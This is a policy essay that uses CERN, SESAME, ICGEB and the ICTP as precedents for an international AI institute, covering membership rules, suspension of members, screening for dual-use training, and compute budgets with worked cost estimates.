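Suspension kept Russian delegates out of Council meetings, but scientists at Russian institutes could keep working at CERN under a separate cooperation agreement. CERN decided not to renew that agreement, which expired at the end of November 2024. Days earlier, *CERN International Relations Update* (Tsesmelis, 2024) still listed Russia as a suspended observer, but Russia is now in none of CERN's four classes.

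The process took more than two and a half years, which gave the experiments time to replace Russian staff and equipment, and the scientists some time to look for posts at institutes elsewhere. An immediate ban would have been a stronger protest, but it would have disrupted experiments that Ukrainian and other physicists also depended on.

The Council recalled in its resolution of 8 March 2022 that CERN's values had always rested on collaboration across borders "as an instrument of peace". The staff association quoted this in a September 2025 letter to the Council's president and CERN's director-general about what it called a humanitarian catastrophe in the Middle East (CERN Staff Association's *Conflict and humanitarian situation in the Middle East*). Israel is a full member with a vote, so acting against it would be a much bigger step than suspending an observer. A written rule on which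 acts justify suspension would at least let the Council explain why it treated two wars differently, though the decision would still be hard.

### From a Berlin machine to a laboratory in Jordan

A synchrotron works rather like a giant microscope. At SESAME, a small accelerator starts the electrons moving, and a second one raises their energy and feeds them into a ring 133 metres around, where they travel at nearly the speed of light. Magnets bend their path, and the electrons give off intense light, including X-rays, as they turn. Pipes called beamlines carry this light to workstations, where scientists shine it on a sample and record how the sample absorbs or scatters it. From this they can work out which elements the sample contains and how its atoms are arranged. Several teams can work at once, each on its own beamline.

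The main account of the laboratory's history is by Lausi, Gillies and Heuer (2025), in *SESAME*. All three have worked for SESAME or CERN. In 1997 supporters of a Middle Eastern laboratory asked for BESSY I, a Berlin synchrotron that was due to close. The German government agreed to donate it if someone else paid to dismantle and move it.

Jordan beat five other countries to host SESAME. It offered land and money for a building, and according to GeekWire it had diplomatic relations with all the other founding members. Personal contacts helped too. Herwig Schopper, who led SESAME's interim council, could not get a meeting at the right level of government until a former student in Amman invited him to dinner with a minister and a prince. He saw the king the next day and left with a written agreement.

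In 2004 SESAME dropped the plan to rebuild BESSY I and decided to build a new, more powerful main ring, using the German parts only to feed electrons into it. This meant finding much more money, but under the old plan the laboratory would have had trouble attracting good scientists to a machine that Berlin had already replaced. A donor that offered an AI institute its old chips would be making a similar gift. The chips might persuade governments to join, but the institute would soon have to buy new ones.

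SESAME's members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Türkiye. Iran and Pakistan do not recognise Israel, and Türkiye does not recognise Cyprus. Bahrain was a founding member but later left. Lausi and colleagues note that Pakistan has also indicated an "inclination to leave", though it was still a member in May 2026.

SESAME has recently added an associate membership class. Germany signed up on 11 September 2026, and the Jordanian news site Khaberni (2026), citing SESAME's statement, reported that it was the first country to do so. EuropaWire's *Iraq Joins SESAME Laboratory as First Associate Member* (2023) had said the same of Iraq, which presumably never completed the process.

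### Who paid for it

SESAME has been short of money from the start. In March 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Türkiye each promised $5 million towards construction. This encouraged the EU to provide €5 million in 2013, which CERN used to work with SESAME on designing and buying the main ring's magnets. Italy added €1 million in 2014 for the equipment that accelerates the electrons.

In 2025, Iran had still not managed to pay its quarter of the promised $20 million, probably because sanctions make it hard to transfer money. Even so, the promise seems to have been useful, because the European donors wanted to see that the region's governments were committed.

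GeekWire reported that cash contributions to construction came to only $25 million. Much of the rest was donated equipment. Germany, Switzerland, Britain and Italy supplied most of the parts for the beamlines, the EU paid for one beamline, and five German research centres paid for another. Türkiye built the sixth beamline, the first to be built by a member. Lausi and colleagues expected it to start up in 2025.

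Donated equipment can raise a laboratory's running costs, since each new beamline needs staff and maintenance, but SESAME's solar plant lowers them. In 2016 the Jordanian government gave the laboratory 5 million dinars, about $7 million, from EU funds for clean energy. The plant opened in February 2019 and supplies all of the laboratory's electricity. For members that struggle to pay their yearly contributions, this may be the most useful gift SESAME has received. An AI institute would use far more power in proportion to its staff, so its founders should ask donors for electricity as well as chips.

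### What it has produced, and for whom

SESAME's first users arrived in July 2018, and by March 2025 their work had led to 133 papers, or about 20 a year. Researchers have used the laboratory to study battery materials, copper in ancient human teeth, and polluted soil near a Jordanian steel factory. Lausi and colleagues call the science world-class. The numbers alone support a more modest claim, that SESAME is a small, working laboratory with growing demand. It has built six beamlines and has space for more than 20.

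Scientists from 45 countries had sent in 1,038 proposals by 2025. The laboratory was receiving about 150 every six months and approving 50–60% of them, or roughly 80 experiments. International experts judge the proposals on scientific quality.

This is a fair way to choose experiments, but it does not give the members equal use of the machine. DW's *SESAME Field Trip* reported that scientists from wealthy universities were more likely to win time on it. SESAME has a reason to favour them, because good results attract more users and donors. DW also described the difficulties of Palestinian scientists, some of whose universities rely on equipment from the 1950s. Checkpoints and road closures can make it hard for them to reach their own laboratories, let alone one in another country.

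A member can avoid competing for time by paying for a beamline. Türkiye funded one and reserves part of the time on it for Turkish users. SESAME is considering a similar beamline for African scientists, though it would need funding. Meanwhile, an EU project due to run until the end of 2027 is training researchers from Africa and the Middle East to use synchrotrons.

### Assassinations and two wars

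In 2010 bombs in Tehran killed two Iranian physicists who had been involved in SESAME, Masoud Alimohammadi in January and Majid Shahriari in November. Iran blamed Israel. There is no public evidence that the killers chose either man because of SESAME, and Shahriari had also worked on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran stayed in SESAME, and 16 months after the second killing it made the same funding promise as Israel.

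Israel and Iran went to war for 12 days in June 2025. Jordan closed its airspace on 13 June, so foreign users could not have flown in (Mowers, 2025, *Jordan Suspends Airspace Amid Regional Tensions*). Another war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Banks (2026), in *Researchers express 'grave concern' over attacks on Iranian institutions and science*, reported damage to several Iranian universities and research institutes. Many others closed and moved their courses online, with limited internet access. The 2025 war had also damaged two of Israel's main research institutions, the Weizmann Institute and Ben Gurion University. In July 2026 Jordan condemned alleged attacks that it called a violation of its sovereignty (The Jordan Times, 2026).

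SESAME kept going. Its Council met in May 2026 at the European synchrotron in Grenoble, and ESRF (2026), which runs that synchrotron, still listed Iran and Israel as SESAME members. Experiments were delayed a little. Ankara University's *SESAME call for proposals announcement* (2025) gave October 2026 as the start of the next period for experiments, but the call SESAME later issued covers January to June 2027. The war may have caused the delay, but a technical problem or a change of schedule could also explain it.

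Iranian scientists have probably lost much more than three months. Their country still has its seat on the Council, but a researcher whose university is closed or damaged can't easily prepare samples or travel to Jordan.

### Building peace, or surviving without it

SESAME's founders wanted it to improve both science and relations in the region. They believed that working together would be a small step towards better relations, according to Physics Today's *SESAME opens as a scientific beacon in the Middle East* (2017). Areej Abuhammad, a protein researcher at the University of Jordan, told Symmetry in *Shining with possibility* that contact would teach scientists from the region to "trust and respect each other", though she did not expect this to solve the region's problems quickly.

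Abuhammad may well be right about the scientists, although those who go to SESAME have already decided they can share a building with people from the other side. A survey of users before and after their visits, with applicants who did not get beam time as a comparison group, would help show whether the visits change anyone's mind. There is no sign that the laboratory has changed what governments do. Two of its members have fought two wars since June 2025, and Lausi and colleagues, who admire the project, admit that its second objective "remains elusive".

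CERN, which supporters often cite, probably benefited more from good relations among its members than it contributed to them. The countries that founded it in 1954 had recently been at war, but they had already made peace, and most of the large ones were military allies or about to become so. SESAME has had to operate without good relations among its members.

The evidence is much stronger for a narrower claim, that a shared laboratory can survive hostility between its members. Iran and Israel have both stayed in SESAME through assassinations and open war, whereas UNESCO resolutions were enough to start a boycott of the ICTP in 1974. SESAME has also kept outside support, and Germany became an associate after both wars had begun. Llewellyn Smith (2026), in *We cannot let diplomatic conflicts stop scientists from working together*, argued that blocking such collaboration does increasing harm.

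A less flattering explanation for SESAME's survival is that its members have little reason to leave. They owe a modest fee, which some pay late or not at all, and they do not have to limit their armed forces or industries, or admit inspectors. An AI risk agreement would require much more, so SESAME's survival is only weak evidence that such an agreement would outlast a war between its members. It is better evidence that rivals could share a training centre or a safety laboratory.

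### Graded or equal membership for AI

A "CERN for AI" should follow CERN's fee system more closely than its voting rules. A fee based on national income, with a reduced rate for poorer countries, would let most governments afford to join. But if the institution is part of an agreement to limit AI risks, a country that accepts the same limits as everyone else should have a vote on them, even if it pays very little. Otherwise, richer countries could tighten or loosen those limits without its consent.

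If every state had an equal vote on everything, many small contributors could approve a budget that a few rich countries would have to fund, and those countries might leave. The institution could give each state one vote on safety and access but require the main funders' support for the budget, as CGIAR does.

An international AI institution should decide how to share out computing time separately from who may join. SESAME's experience suggests that if experts judge every proposal on quality alone, strong universities will get most of the time. Part of it could go to members with little computing power of their own, along with help in preparing proposals so that they use it. Remote access would remove some of the obstacles that keep Palestinians from reaching SESAME. It would also let work continue when airspace closes, as long as researchers have an internet connection.

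An associate class would still be useful for governments that want training but are not ready to accept limits on AI. They could attend courses and use models that are safe to publish, and full members could keep exclusive access to the more capable ones.

### When to suspend a member

The charter should treat a breach of the institution's own rules differently from a war or other crisis unrelated to AI. If a government helps someone steal a protected model, or refuses an inspection it had agreed to, the institution should immediately cut off its access to dangerous models and related computing. CERN could take more than two years to end its work with Russian institutes because their physicists posed no danger while they finished, but an AI institution might not have that much time.

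For other conflicts, CERN and SESAME are two reasonable precedents. CERN quickly removed Russia's seat and let the scientific work end on a fixed date. SESAME keeps everyone, because a laboratory meant to bring Israelis and Iranians together would lose much of its purpose if it expelled either. SESAME's approach is probably better for an institution tied to a risk agreement, since the states most likely to quarrel may also be the ones whose AI programmes most need limits. Such an institution would need a host country willing to admit scientists from all these states, even in wartime.

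A state should not vote on its own suspension, and the suspension should end after a year unless the other members renew it. The institution should also keep exchanging reports of AI accidents with a suspended government, because a dangerous system can escape from a laboratory there as easily as from one in any other member state.

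## Teaching a technology that can be misused: the genetic engineering centre ICGEB

The genetic engineering centre ICGEB mainly passes on laboratory skills, which scientists can use to make vaccines or weapons, whereas CERN and SESAME control access to machines. ICGEB's *Member States* says that nationals of all its members may apply for its training and funding, and the members include China, Cuba, Iran, Pakistan, Russia and Syria. This probably makes ICGEB the closest precedent for an institute that would teach AI to scientists from almost anywhere.

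### Six candidates and a disputed vote

In 1981 experts advising the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) proposed a centre that would bring genetic engineering to developing countries. Eight scientists then visited the six countries whose offers to host it had arrived in time. UNIDO's *Report of the Selected Committee* (1983) gives their verdicts, which depended mostly on whether a site could attract about 50 excellent scientists.

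Brussels had the best science, but the Belgian government had made no clear promise of money. Trieste's science was only adequate, and the nearest active genetic engineering group was 400 km away. But Italy offered about $19.5 million for the centre to spend as it liked, and the ICTP had already shown that an international institute could do well in the city. The committee also thought Thailand suitable, though its scientific community was small. It rejected Cuba, Pakistan and India. In India's case, New Delhi had few relevant laboratories, and the committee doubted that the country could import enzymes and chemicals quickly enough.

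Governments adopted the centre's statutes in Madrid in September 1983 but could not agree on a site. UNIDO's *Plenipotentiary Meeting on the Establishment of the International Centre for Genetic Engineering* (1984) records that they met in Vienna the following April and divided the centre between Trieste and New Delhi. Thirteen countries voted for this, three voted against, two abstained and seven took no part. Tunisia withdrew an offer of $27.2 million. Thailand, the only developing country the committee had recommended as a site, refused to vote. Egypt argued that the decision was invalid because only 12 delegations had brought formal authority to make it.

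So governments passed over the best scientific site and chose one that the experts had rejected. But the New Delhi laboratory has lasted, and in 2025 it opened a biofoundry, an automated facility for engineering microbes. The experts may have been right about India in 1983 but underestimated how much a host can improve once it has the institution.

The centre started slowly. Bono reported in *UN Opens Trieste Biotech Lab* that its leaders were unsure of future funding and worried about attracting good senior staff. Its statutes, which needed 24 countries to join before taking effect, came into force only in February 1994. Egypt, Pakistan and Sudan, which had voted against the sites, are all members today, but Belgium and Thailand are not. The founders of an AI institute could avoid some of these problems by agreeing on the voting rule before any country makes an offer.

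### Who belongs and who pays

The United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan are not members of ICGEB. The centre can manage without them because it can buy most of its equipment and chemicals on the open market. An AI institute could buy chips the same way if export rules allowed, but it would still depend on companies for frontier models.

Each member has a seat on the Board of Governors, which approves the budget by a two-thirds majority of those voting. All members have had to pay assessed contributions since 1999, according to UNOSSC's *26th session of the ICGEB Board of Governors, Trieste, Italy,18-19 November 2020*. Italy pays the most, followed by India and South Africa, the other two countries with ICGEB laboratories.

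ICGEB's core budget was about €20.2 million in 2025, and outside funding added another €13.2 million, or about 40% of the total. Its financial rules divide the regular budget into work whose funding is secure or very likely, and additional work that goes ahead only if the money arrives. The rule is sensible for an institution whose members may pay late. An AI institute could use it to avoid promising computing time it can't yet pay for.

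ICGEB had 726 personnel in 2023, 597 of them scientific, as Engineering News' *International genetic engineering and biotechnology body holds top level meeting in SA* reported. It also has a regional research centre in Taizhou, China. In May 2026 ICGEB's Board decided to seek a host for a laboratory in Latin America, according to its *Landmark Board Session Highlights Scientific Growth and Global Expansion*.

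### What members get

Scientists can apply for fellowships in ICGEB's laboratories, places on its courses, and research grants to use at home. MESA's *ICGEB Call for Applications* lists a maximum of €25,000 for the 2026 grants. Projects must have international collaborators, and laboratories in Italy may not apply. ICGEB received a record 847 applications for that year. The Board now lets grant holders spend up to 30% of the money on local students and postdoctoral researchers, so a small grant can also help train people who never leave the country.

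ICGEB also helps companies and public laboratories learn to make biological products, a process called technology transfer. For example, a course in November 2026 used filgrastim, a protein that helps patients recover white blood cells after chemotherapy, to teach ten people working in African vaccine manufacturing.

ICGEB's *Training for African vaccine manufacturing* (2026) describes a course that began with five weeks of online study on licensing, manufacturing standards and how to plan a transfer. Participants then spent five days in Trieste, where they prepared a fermenter, the tank in which engineered cells grow and make the protein, and added the starting culture. They recovered and processed material from the cells, tested for leftover DNA and analysed the proteins. Staff also demonstrated filtration and chromatography, which separate a medicine from everything else in the tank.

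After a week of this, a participant knows what a transfer requires, but their employer still needs a production line, a licence if someone else owns the process, and a regulator's approval before it can supply a hospital. ICGEB taught participants how to receive a technology, which is different from licensing filgrastim to their companies.

A transfer in Ethiopia has got further. With ICGEB's help, researchers there have developed food products from enset, a local staple crop related to the banana. ICGEB's *Science Reaching People* reports that the Italian foreign ministry is paying to extend the programme across the Horn of Africa and into Kenya and Uganda. ICGEB's account of the 2026 Board meeting also lists industrial projects in seven countries, including Iran, but gives no sales or production figures to show how well they have worked.

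### A promise to share, without inspectors

A factory that made a biological weapon would also have to grow cells in a tank, harvest them and purify the product. Equipment and general training are therefore weak evidence of a laboratory's purpose.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Under Article X, its members promise to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Under Article III, they must not help anyone to acquire a biological weapon. Developing countries have long complained that richer ones use export controls to avoid their obligations under Article X, while governments that run those controls reply that Article III requires them.

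This argument is hard to settle because the convention has no inspectors, only a small support unit in Geneva. Negotiations on a system of declarations and visits collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft. A country that shares nuclear technology can at least ask the IAEA to check how the recipient uses it.

ICGEB is one of the places where Article X has some practical effect. In 2026 it offered biosecurity fellowships funded by Norway through the UN's disarmament office and the convention's support unit. Scientists could spend two months, or in some cases up to six, in Italy, India, South Africa or China. The subjects included detecting biological threats, studying pathogens, editing genes and using AI in biotechnology.

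Applicants had to come from an ICGEB member state or a country eligible for development aid, but their country did not have to belong to the weapons convention. Egyptians could apply, for example, although Egypt signed the convention in 1972 and had still not ratified it decades later. This rule helps the fellowships reach scientists who could improve disease control, but it gives their governments no extra reason to join the convention.

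### What ICGEB does about misuse

ICGEB's statutes commit it to "peaceful uses" of genetic engineering (ECOLEX, *Statutes of the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology*, 1983). In 2005 it presented ideas for a scientists' code of conduct at a meeting of the convention's members. Such a code can help honest scientists recognise dangerous experiments, but it doesn't stop anyone who chooses to ignore it.

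Safety training is a larger part of its work. Biosafety means preventing accidents with dangerous organisms, and biosecurity means preventing their theft and deliberate misuse. ICGEB's BIO-GUARD fellowships, which Italy funds, give African scientists six months of training in both, and in pathogen detection and synthetic biology. A related programme offers African researchers biosecurity grants of up to €15,000, according to DevelopmentAid's *Request for Proposals* (2026). The Trieste site also has a new Biosafety Level 3 laboratory, according to IANS's *Dr Jitendra Singh visits ICGEB Trieste in Italy* (2026). Such laboratories have sealed rooms and filtered air for work on germs that can cause serious disease when inhaled.

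The screening of applicants looks much weaker. The main criteria for the 2026 biosecurity fellowships were project quality, the applicant's CV and the likely benefit to the home country. Applicants to the three main laboratories had to send a CV, an identity document, usually proof of English, and a letter from the group leader who would supervise them. The call mentions no security check. Host governments may run their own checks when they issue visas. A supervisor who plans the project with an applicant might also notice something odd, but supervisors who want more help in the laboratory aren't independent judges of who should be admitted.

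ICGEB can decide what people do in its own laboratories, but it has no authority to inspect its members' laboratories or monitor former fellows who go to work at military institutes.

### How much a clean record proves

There is no publicly known case of anyone using ICGEB training to make a weapon. This is some evidence that the training is safe, but simple arithmetic shows how little. ICGEB has awarded 350 fellowships to African scientists since its Cape Town laboratory opened about 20 years ago. Suppose that these went to 350 different people, that each had the same probability p of misusing the training, and that every misuse would have come to light. The largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases is given by:

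(1 − p)³⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0085, or about 1 in 117

The real risk is probably far lower, but this record alone can't rule out a risk of 1 in 117. If only half the misuse came to light, it couldn't rule out a risk of 1 in 59. That failure rate would be tolerable for many training programmes, but not for one in which a single failure could kill thousands of people.

Governments have also hidden large programmes for years. The Soviet Union helped to found the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Other governments learned its scale mainly from defectors. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons. One of the programme's leading scientists had studied a plant disease for her doctorate in Britain. Her case shows that ordinary scientific education can contribute to a weapons programme, and that checking a student's research topic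 might not reveal the danger.

It also suggests a better argument in ICGEB's favour. Its fellows already have degrees and could learn most of the techniques at a university. If ICGEB closed, a government determined to misuse the technology would lose very little, while a small country trying to identify an outbreak might lose much more. The case for open training therefore depends more on how little danger it adds than on its clean record. That argument weakens as the training becomes more specialised, and it would not justify teaching a rare method for making a virus more dangerous.

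### Dividing the AI curriculum

Sorting AI skills into safe and dangerous ones would work badly. An engineer can use the same method to teach a model Hausa or to remove its safeguards. A tester who learns to check whether a model can help with a cyberattack also learns how to get that help.

It would be better to restrict particular combinations of skill, model and computing power. In biology, a dangerous project usually requires materials, equipment and long laboratory practice as well as knowledge. In AI, a capable model may supply much of the expertise a user lacks, so access to the model matters more than what the lectures cover.

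| Work | Who may do it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning theory, preparing data, adapting models already judged safe to publish, testing accuracy | Anyone the institute admits | Published materials, ordinary academic selection |
| Testing safeguards, defending computer networks, using AI to design proteins | People with an approved project | The institute's own computers, activity logs, a supervisor and a separate reviewer |
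| Measuring how far an advanced model could help with a weapon or a major cyberattack | A small vetted team | No general course, and detailed results only for those who need them to fix the problem |

Most students would need only the work in the first row, which includes nearly everything that a hospital, university or farm ministry would use. The institute should teach safety for this work too, as ICGEB does, because careless users are much more common than malicious ones.

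For the restricted work, it should check the applicant's identity, employer and proposed project. Banning whole nationalities would be simpler, but it would exclude many honest scientists and miss dangerous people with acceptable passports. It would also revive the quarrel over Article X, in which poorer countries suspect that richer ones use security as an excuse to keep technology for themselves. Written criteria and a right of appeal would make that suspicion easier to answer.

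The members' board could set the general rules by a two-thirds vote, as ICGEB's does for its budget. A small review group with experts in AI, computer security and biology from several regions should decide on individual projects. The group should be able to stop a project the same day, and neither the director nor a majority of governments should be able to order it to approve one. The board could examine the group's decisions every year and replace reviewers who were too lax or too strict.

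Host governments could still veto applicants by refusing them visas. The founders should ask the host to promise to decide visa applications quickly and refuse them only for reasons specific to the applicant. Otherwise admission would depend on the host's foreign policy. Remote teaching would reduce this problem for the open courses, but applicants for the most sensitive work would still have to come in person.

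## Budgeting for computing power: why physics theory was cheaper to share than AI

A shared AI institute has to pay for the computers it works on, and probably for the chips its associates use after they go home. The ICTP largely avoided this cost. De Greiff records that when critics said in 1963 that the ICTP needed a $1 million computer, a panel of physicists replied that about $100,000 worth of computing time might be enough.

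The argument that AI is harder to share goes like this:

1. A visit to Trieste gives a theorist the colleagues, journals and time that are missing at home, and the work can continue afterwards with little equipment.
2. An AI researcher loses the institute's chips when the visit ends, and the experiments stop.
3. The institute therefore has to keep paying for compute for as long as the researcher works at home.

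The contrast isn't absolute. Perez and colleagues list research infrastructure and foreign collaborators among the things scientists in developing countries lack. Climate modellers also need computers.

### What the leading companies spend

AI computing is commonly measured in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and the usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train its 2025 model Grok 4, at a cost of $490 million, or about $2 per chip-hour. The newest models have probably cost more. Using Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, Poleg found in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of a frontier training run had grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

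The final training run is only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research. Spending has risen steeply since then. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You put Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. The quarterly figure presumably includes the cost of serving customers.

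AI chips are concentrated in the United States and China. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, gives the United States about 75% of the world's frontier AI compute, China 15%, the EU less than 5% and everyone else about 5%. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* counts only clusters with known locations and gives the United States 77.6% and China 10.8%. Both use Epoch AI's data, so they aren't independent confirmation of each other, and secret clusters would be missing. "Everyone else" also includes Japan, Britain and the Gulf states, which leaves very little for the countries an institute like the ICTP would serve.

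Ownership is concentrated too. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But they rent much of it out. Epoch AI also estimates that the leading AI developers probably used less than half of the world's supply then. An institute with money could therefore rent chips without owning a data centre.

High pay widens the gap further. In *CERN for AI*, published by the think tank International Center for Future Generations, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues set out a plan for a European AI centre that budgets an average of €500,000 a year per staff member. They report that leading companies offer top researchers millions of dollars in shares. These figures date from 2024, and pay may have risen since. Even at an average of €500,000, 100 staff would cost about twice the ICTP's yearly budget.

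Juijn and colleagues argue that academics join companies mainly to test their ideas on a larger scale. If so, good access to compute would let an institute recruit some people for less than a company pays. Without that access, the institute would have trouble competing with companies on either pay or the scale of research.

### The ICTP's budget in chip-hours

Juijn and colleagues estimate that their centre would cost €30–35 billion over three years, and their itemised costs add up to €31.5 billion. The dollar figures below use an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro.

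| | ICTP | Proposed European AI centre |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $54 million for two years | €31.5 billion for three years |
| Budget per year | $27 million | About $12 billion |
| Staff | 161 | 3,000 |
| Yearly budget per member of staff | $168,000 | About $4 million |

The European centre would cost about 450 times as much per year. Chips and the network connecting them make up €18 billion of the total, and buildings, cooling and power equipment another €6.5 billion. Staff would account for only 14%, despite the high salaries. The chips would need about 470 megawatts of power, so a host would have to offer a very large grid connection as well as a site.

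This comparison is a little unfair to AI, because the European centre is supposed to compete with the leading companies. Nobody asks the ICTP to build a particle accelerator. It is more useful to ask how much AI research the ICTP's own budget would buy:

$27 million ÷ $2 = 13.5 million chip-hours a year

That would keep about 1,540 chips running day and night. Repeating Grok 4's training with those chips would take 18 years. The world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

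Denain and Wu's method also gives a rough idea of how large a model 13.5 million chip-hours could train. Their reference chip can do up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, but companies usually get only 15–35% of that in the main stage of training. Taking 25%:

13.5 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations

According to Juijn and colleagues, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 10²⁵ floating-point operations. If the ICTP spent its entire budget for a year on computing, it could buy roughly one final training run for a model of that size, with nothing left for experiments or staff. It would also be a waste of money, because anyone can now download a better model for free.

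### Research that needs few chips

Much useful AI research doesn't involve training a large model. Suppose a team in Kano wants to know whether a model gives safe medical advice in Hausa. It writes 5,000 questions of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), and the model answers each in 1,500 tokens. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the price of that model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output. The test would cost:

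2.5 × $2 + 7.5 × $10 = $80

If a doctor needs five minutes to mark each answer, the marking will take more than 400 hours. The doctor's time costs far more than the computing, and a team in Kano is better placed than one in San Francisco to find the doctor. Tests in which a model works alone on long tasks cost much more to run, because a single attempt can use millions of tokens.

Adapting an existing model can also be cheap. Renting eight chips for two weeks provides about 2,700 chip-hours, which costs about $5,400 at $2 per chip-hour. This is enough for many projects with smaller models, though not for retraining the largest ones. Smaller models are also improving quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that can run on a single consumer chip trail the best models by no more than about a year.

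Juijn and colleagues point out that large multilingual models have repeatedly outperformed smaller models built for a single language. For local languages such as Hausa or Quechua, a shared institute would therefore do better to collect recordings and texts, adapt a large model and test the result than to train a new one from scratch.

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and some of it needs little compute. A student can learn the methods and make discoveries on a small open-weight model with a few chips. But Juijn and colleagues think further progress will require a lot of compute, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. An institute could let associates develop ideas on small models at home and then give the best projects time on a bigger machine.

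### Using other people's models

The argument also assumes that the institute must provide everything itself, which open-weight models make less true. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index of test scores on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

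The gap is somewhat larger by other measures. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen. But even a ten-month lag would hardly matter to someone building a tool for farmers.

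A university doesn't have to own chips to use such a model. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* puts the cost of running a full copy of an earlier model, Kimi K2, on a commercial cloud at about $29,000 a month. A version that stores the weights less precisely can reduce this to $6,500. Paying by the token is cheaper for occasional use.

The price of using AI is also falling fast. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 next year. But researchers generally want the newest models, so an institute's total bill may not fall.

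Remote access is not guaranteed. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. A company can also refuse to serve certain countries, so an institute with members like ICGEB's, which include Iran and Syria, could not count on an American company to serve all of them. The institute should therefore keep a copy of at least one good open-weight model and arrange enough computing power to run it. It also can't assume that Moonshot, Amazon or anyone else will keep publishing such models.

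### Ageing chips and unreleased models

Chips lose their value much faster than a laboratory does. The Decoder reported that by January 2026 the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, brought in less than 10% of the company's AI revenue. Old chips still work and can be useful for teaching, but newer ones do more computing with the same electricity. If an institute buys $100 million worth of chips and replaces them every four years, it needs $25 million a year for replacements alone, which is nearly the ICTP's whole budget.

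Renting avoids this problem, but the length of the contract matters. The Chinese business site TMTPost (2026), citing Anthropic's filing, reported that the company paid considerably more for short-term compute than for similar compute under multi-year contracts. An institute could sign a two- or three-year contract for the computing it always needs and rent the rest as required. A ten-year contract would be a mistake because better chips appear so often.

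Companies also keep some models private. Raschka notes that they may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with such models, so the real gap on his index is at least 93 days. This secrecy matters little for most development work but a great deal for safety research, because a dangerous ability may appear first in a model that outsiders can't use, however large their compute budget.

So the argument is right that AI research needs equipment, but it overstates how much most researchers need. It applies fully to anyone who wants to train frontier models. For someone who tests or adapts models, the missing equipment may cost a few thousand dollars a year, which is more than many universities will pay but which an international institute could easily afford.

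### What training is worth when AI does part of the research

AI systems now write much of the code for AI experiments and can run many of the experiments themselves. Skills that took a doctoral student years to learn may therefore lose much of their value, which is a problem for an institution that mainly provides training.

Denain and Wu found that most research compute goes to work other than final training runs, much of it experiments. If AI agents can design and run those experiments, the number a team completes will depend more on how many chips it can pay for and less on how many people it has. Well-trained researchers with no compute would then be even further behind than they are today.

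But AI can supply some of the help that isolated scientists used to travel for. A model can explain a new paper or look for a mistake in a proof at any hour. Physicists can use this help too, so the ICTP's associates now have a reason to want a computing allowance of their own, and theory may not stay as cheap as it was in Salam's day.

The skills most likely to keep their value are choosing a worthwhile problem and recognising a wrong answer. Both depend on knowing things that are poorly recorded, such as how nurses in a district clinic use a phone. A health ministry also needs someone it trusts to advise it on whether to rely on an AI system, because it may not want to rely on the seller's advice. Any of this could change, so an institute should revise its courses every year and avoid hiring permanent staff to teach one technique.

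The institute could also test what the visits add. If it has more good applicants than places, it could randomly select some to receive both visits and a computing allowance, and others to receive only the allowance. After three years, it could compare the two groups' research and how many people in each were still working in their home countries. If the groups did equally well, the institute should move some of its travel budget to computing.

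### Three sizes of institution

The budgets below are illustrative. They use $2 per chip-hour, and the staff and programme costs for the two smaller sizes are assumptions.

| Size | Cost per year | Compute | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $30 million | $10 million of rented chips and model access | Train and support about 600 researchers; test and adapt models; collect language data | Train a large model, or run big safety experiments |
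| Medium | $300 million | 10,000 chips all year, $175 million | All of that, plus large interpretability studies, thorough testing of the strongest open-weight models, and training models of its own behind the frontier | Keep up with the leading companies |
| Large | $12 billion or more | 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, with two AI chips in each | Train models near the frontier, if its spending keeps pace | Guarantee a place at the frontier |

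**Small.** The $10 million for compute would pay for 2.5 million chip-hours ($5 million), ten full copies of a large open-weight model running all year at the Kimi K2 price ($3.5 million), and $2,500 of access to companies' models for each of 600 researchers ($1.5 million). With an equal share of the chip-hours, each researcher could run eight chips for about three weeks a year. Another $12 million would pay 80 staff an average of $150,000, and $8 million would cover visits and help with researchers' salaries in their home countries. One committed host country could afford this, as Italy has shown with ICTP.

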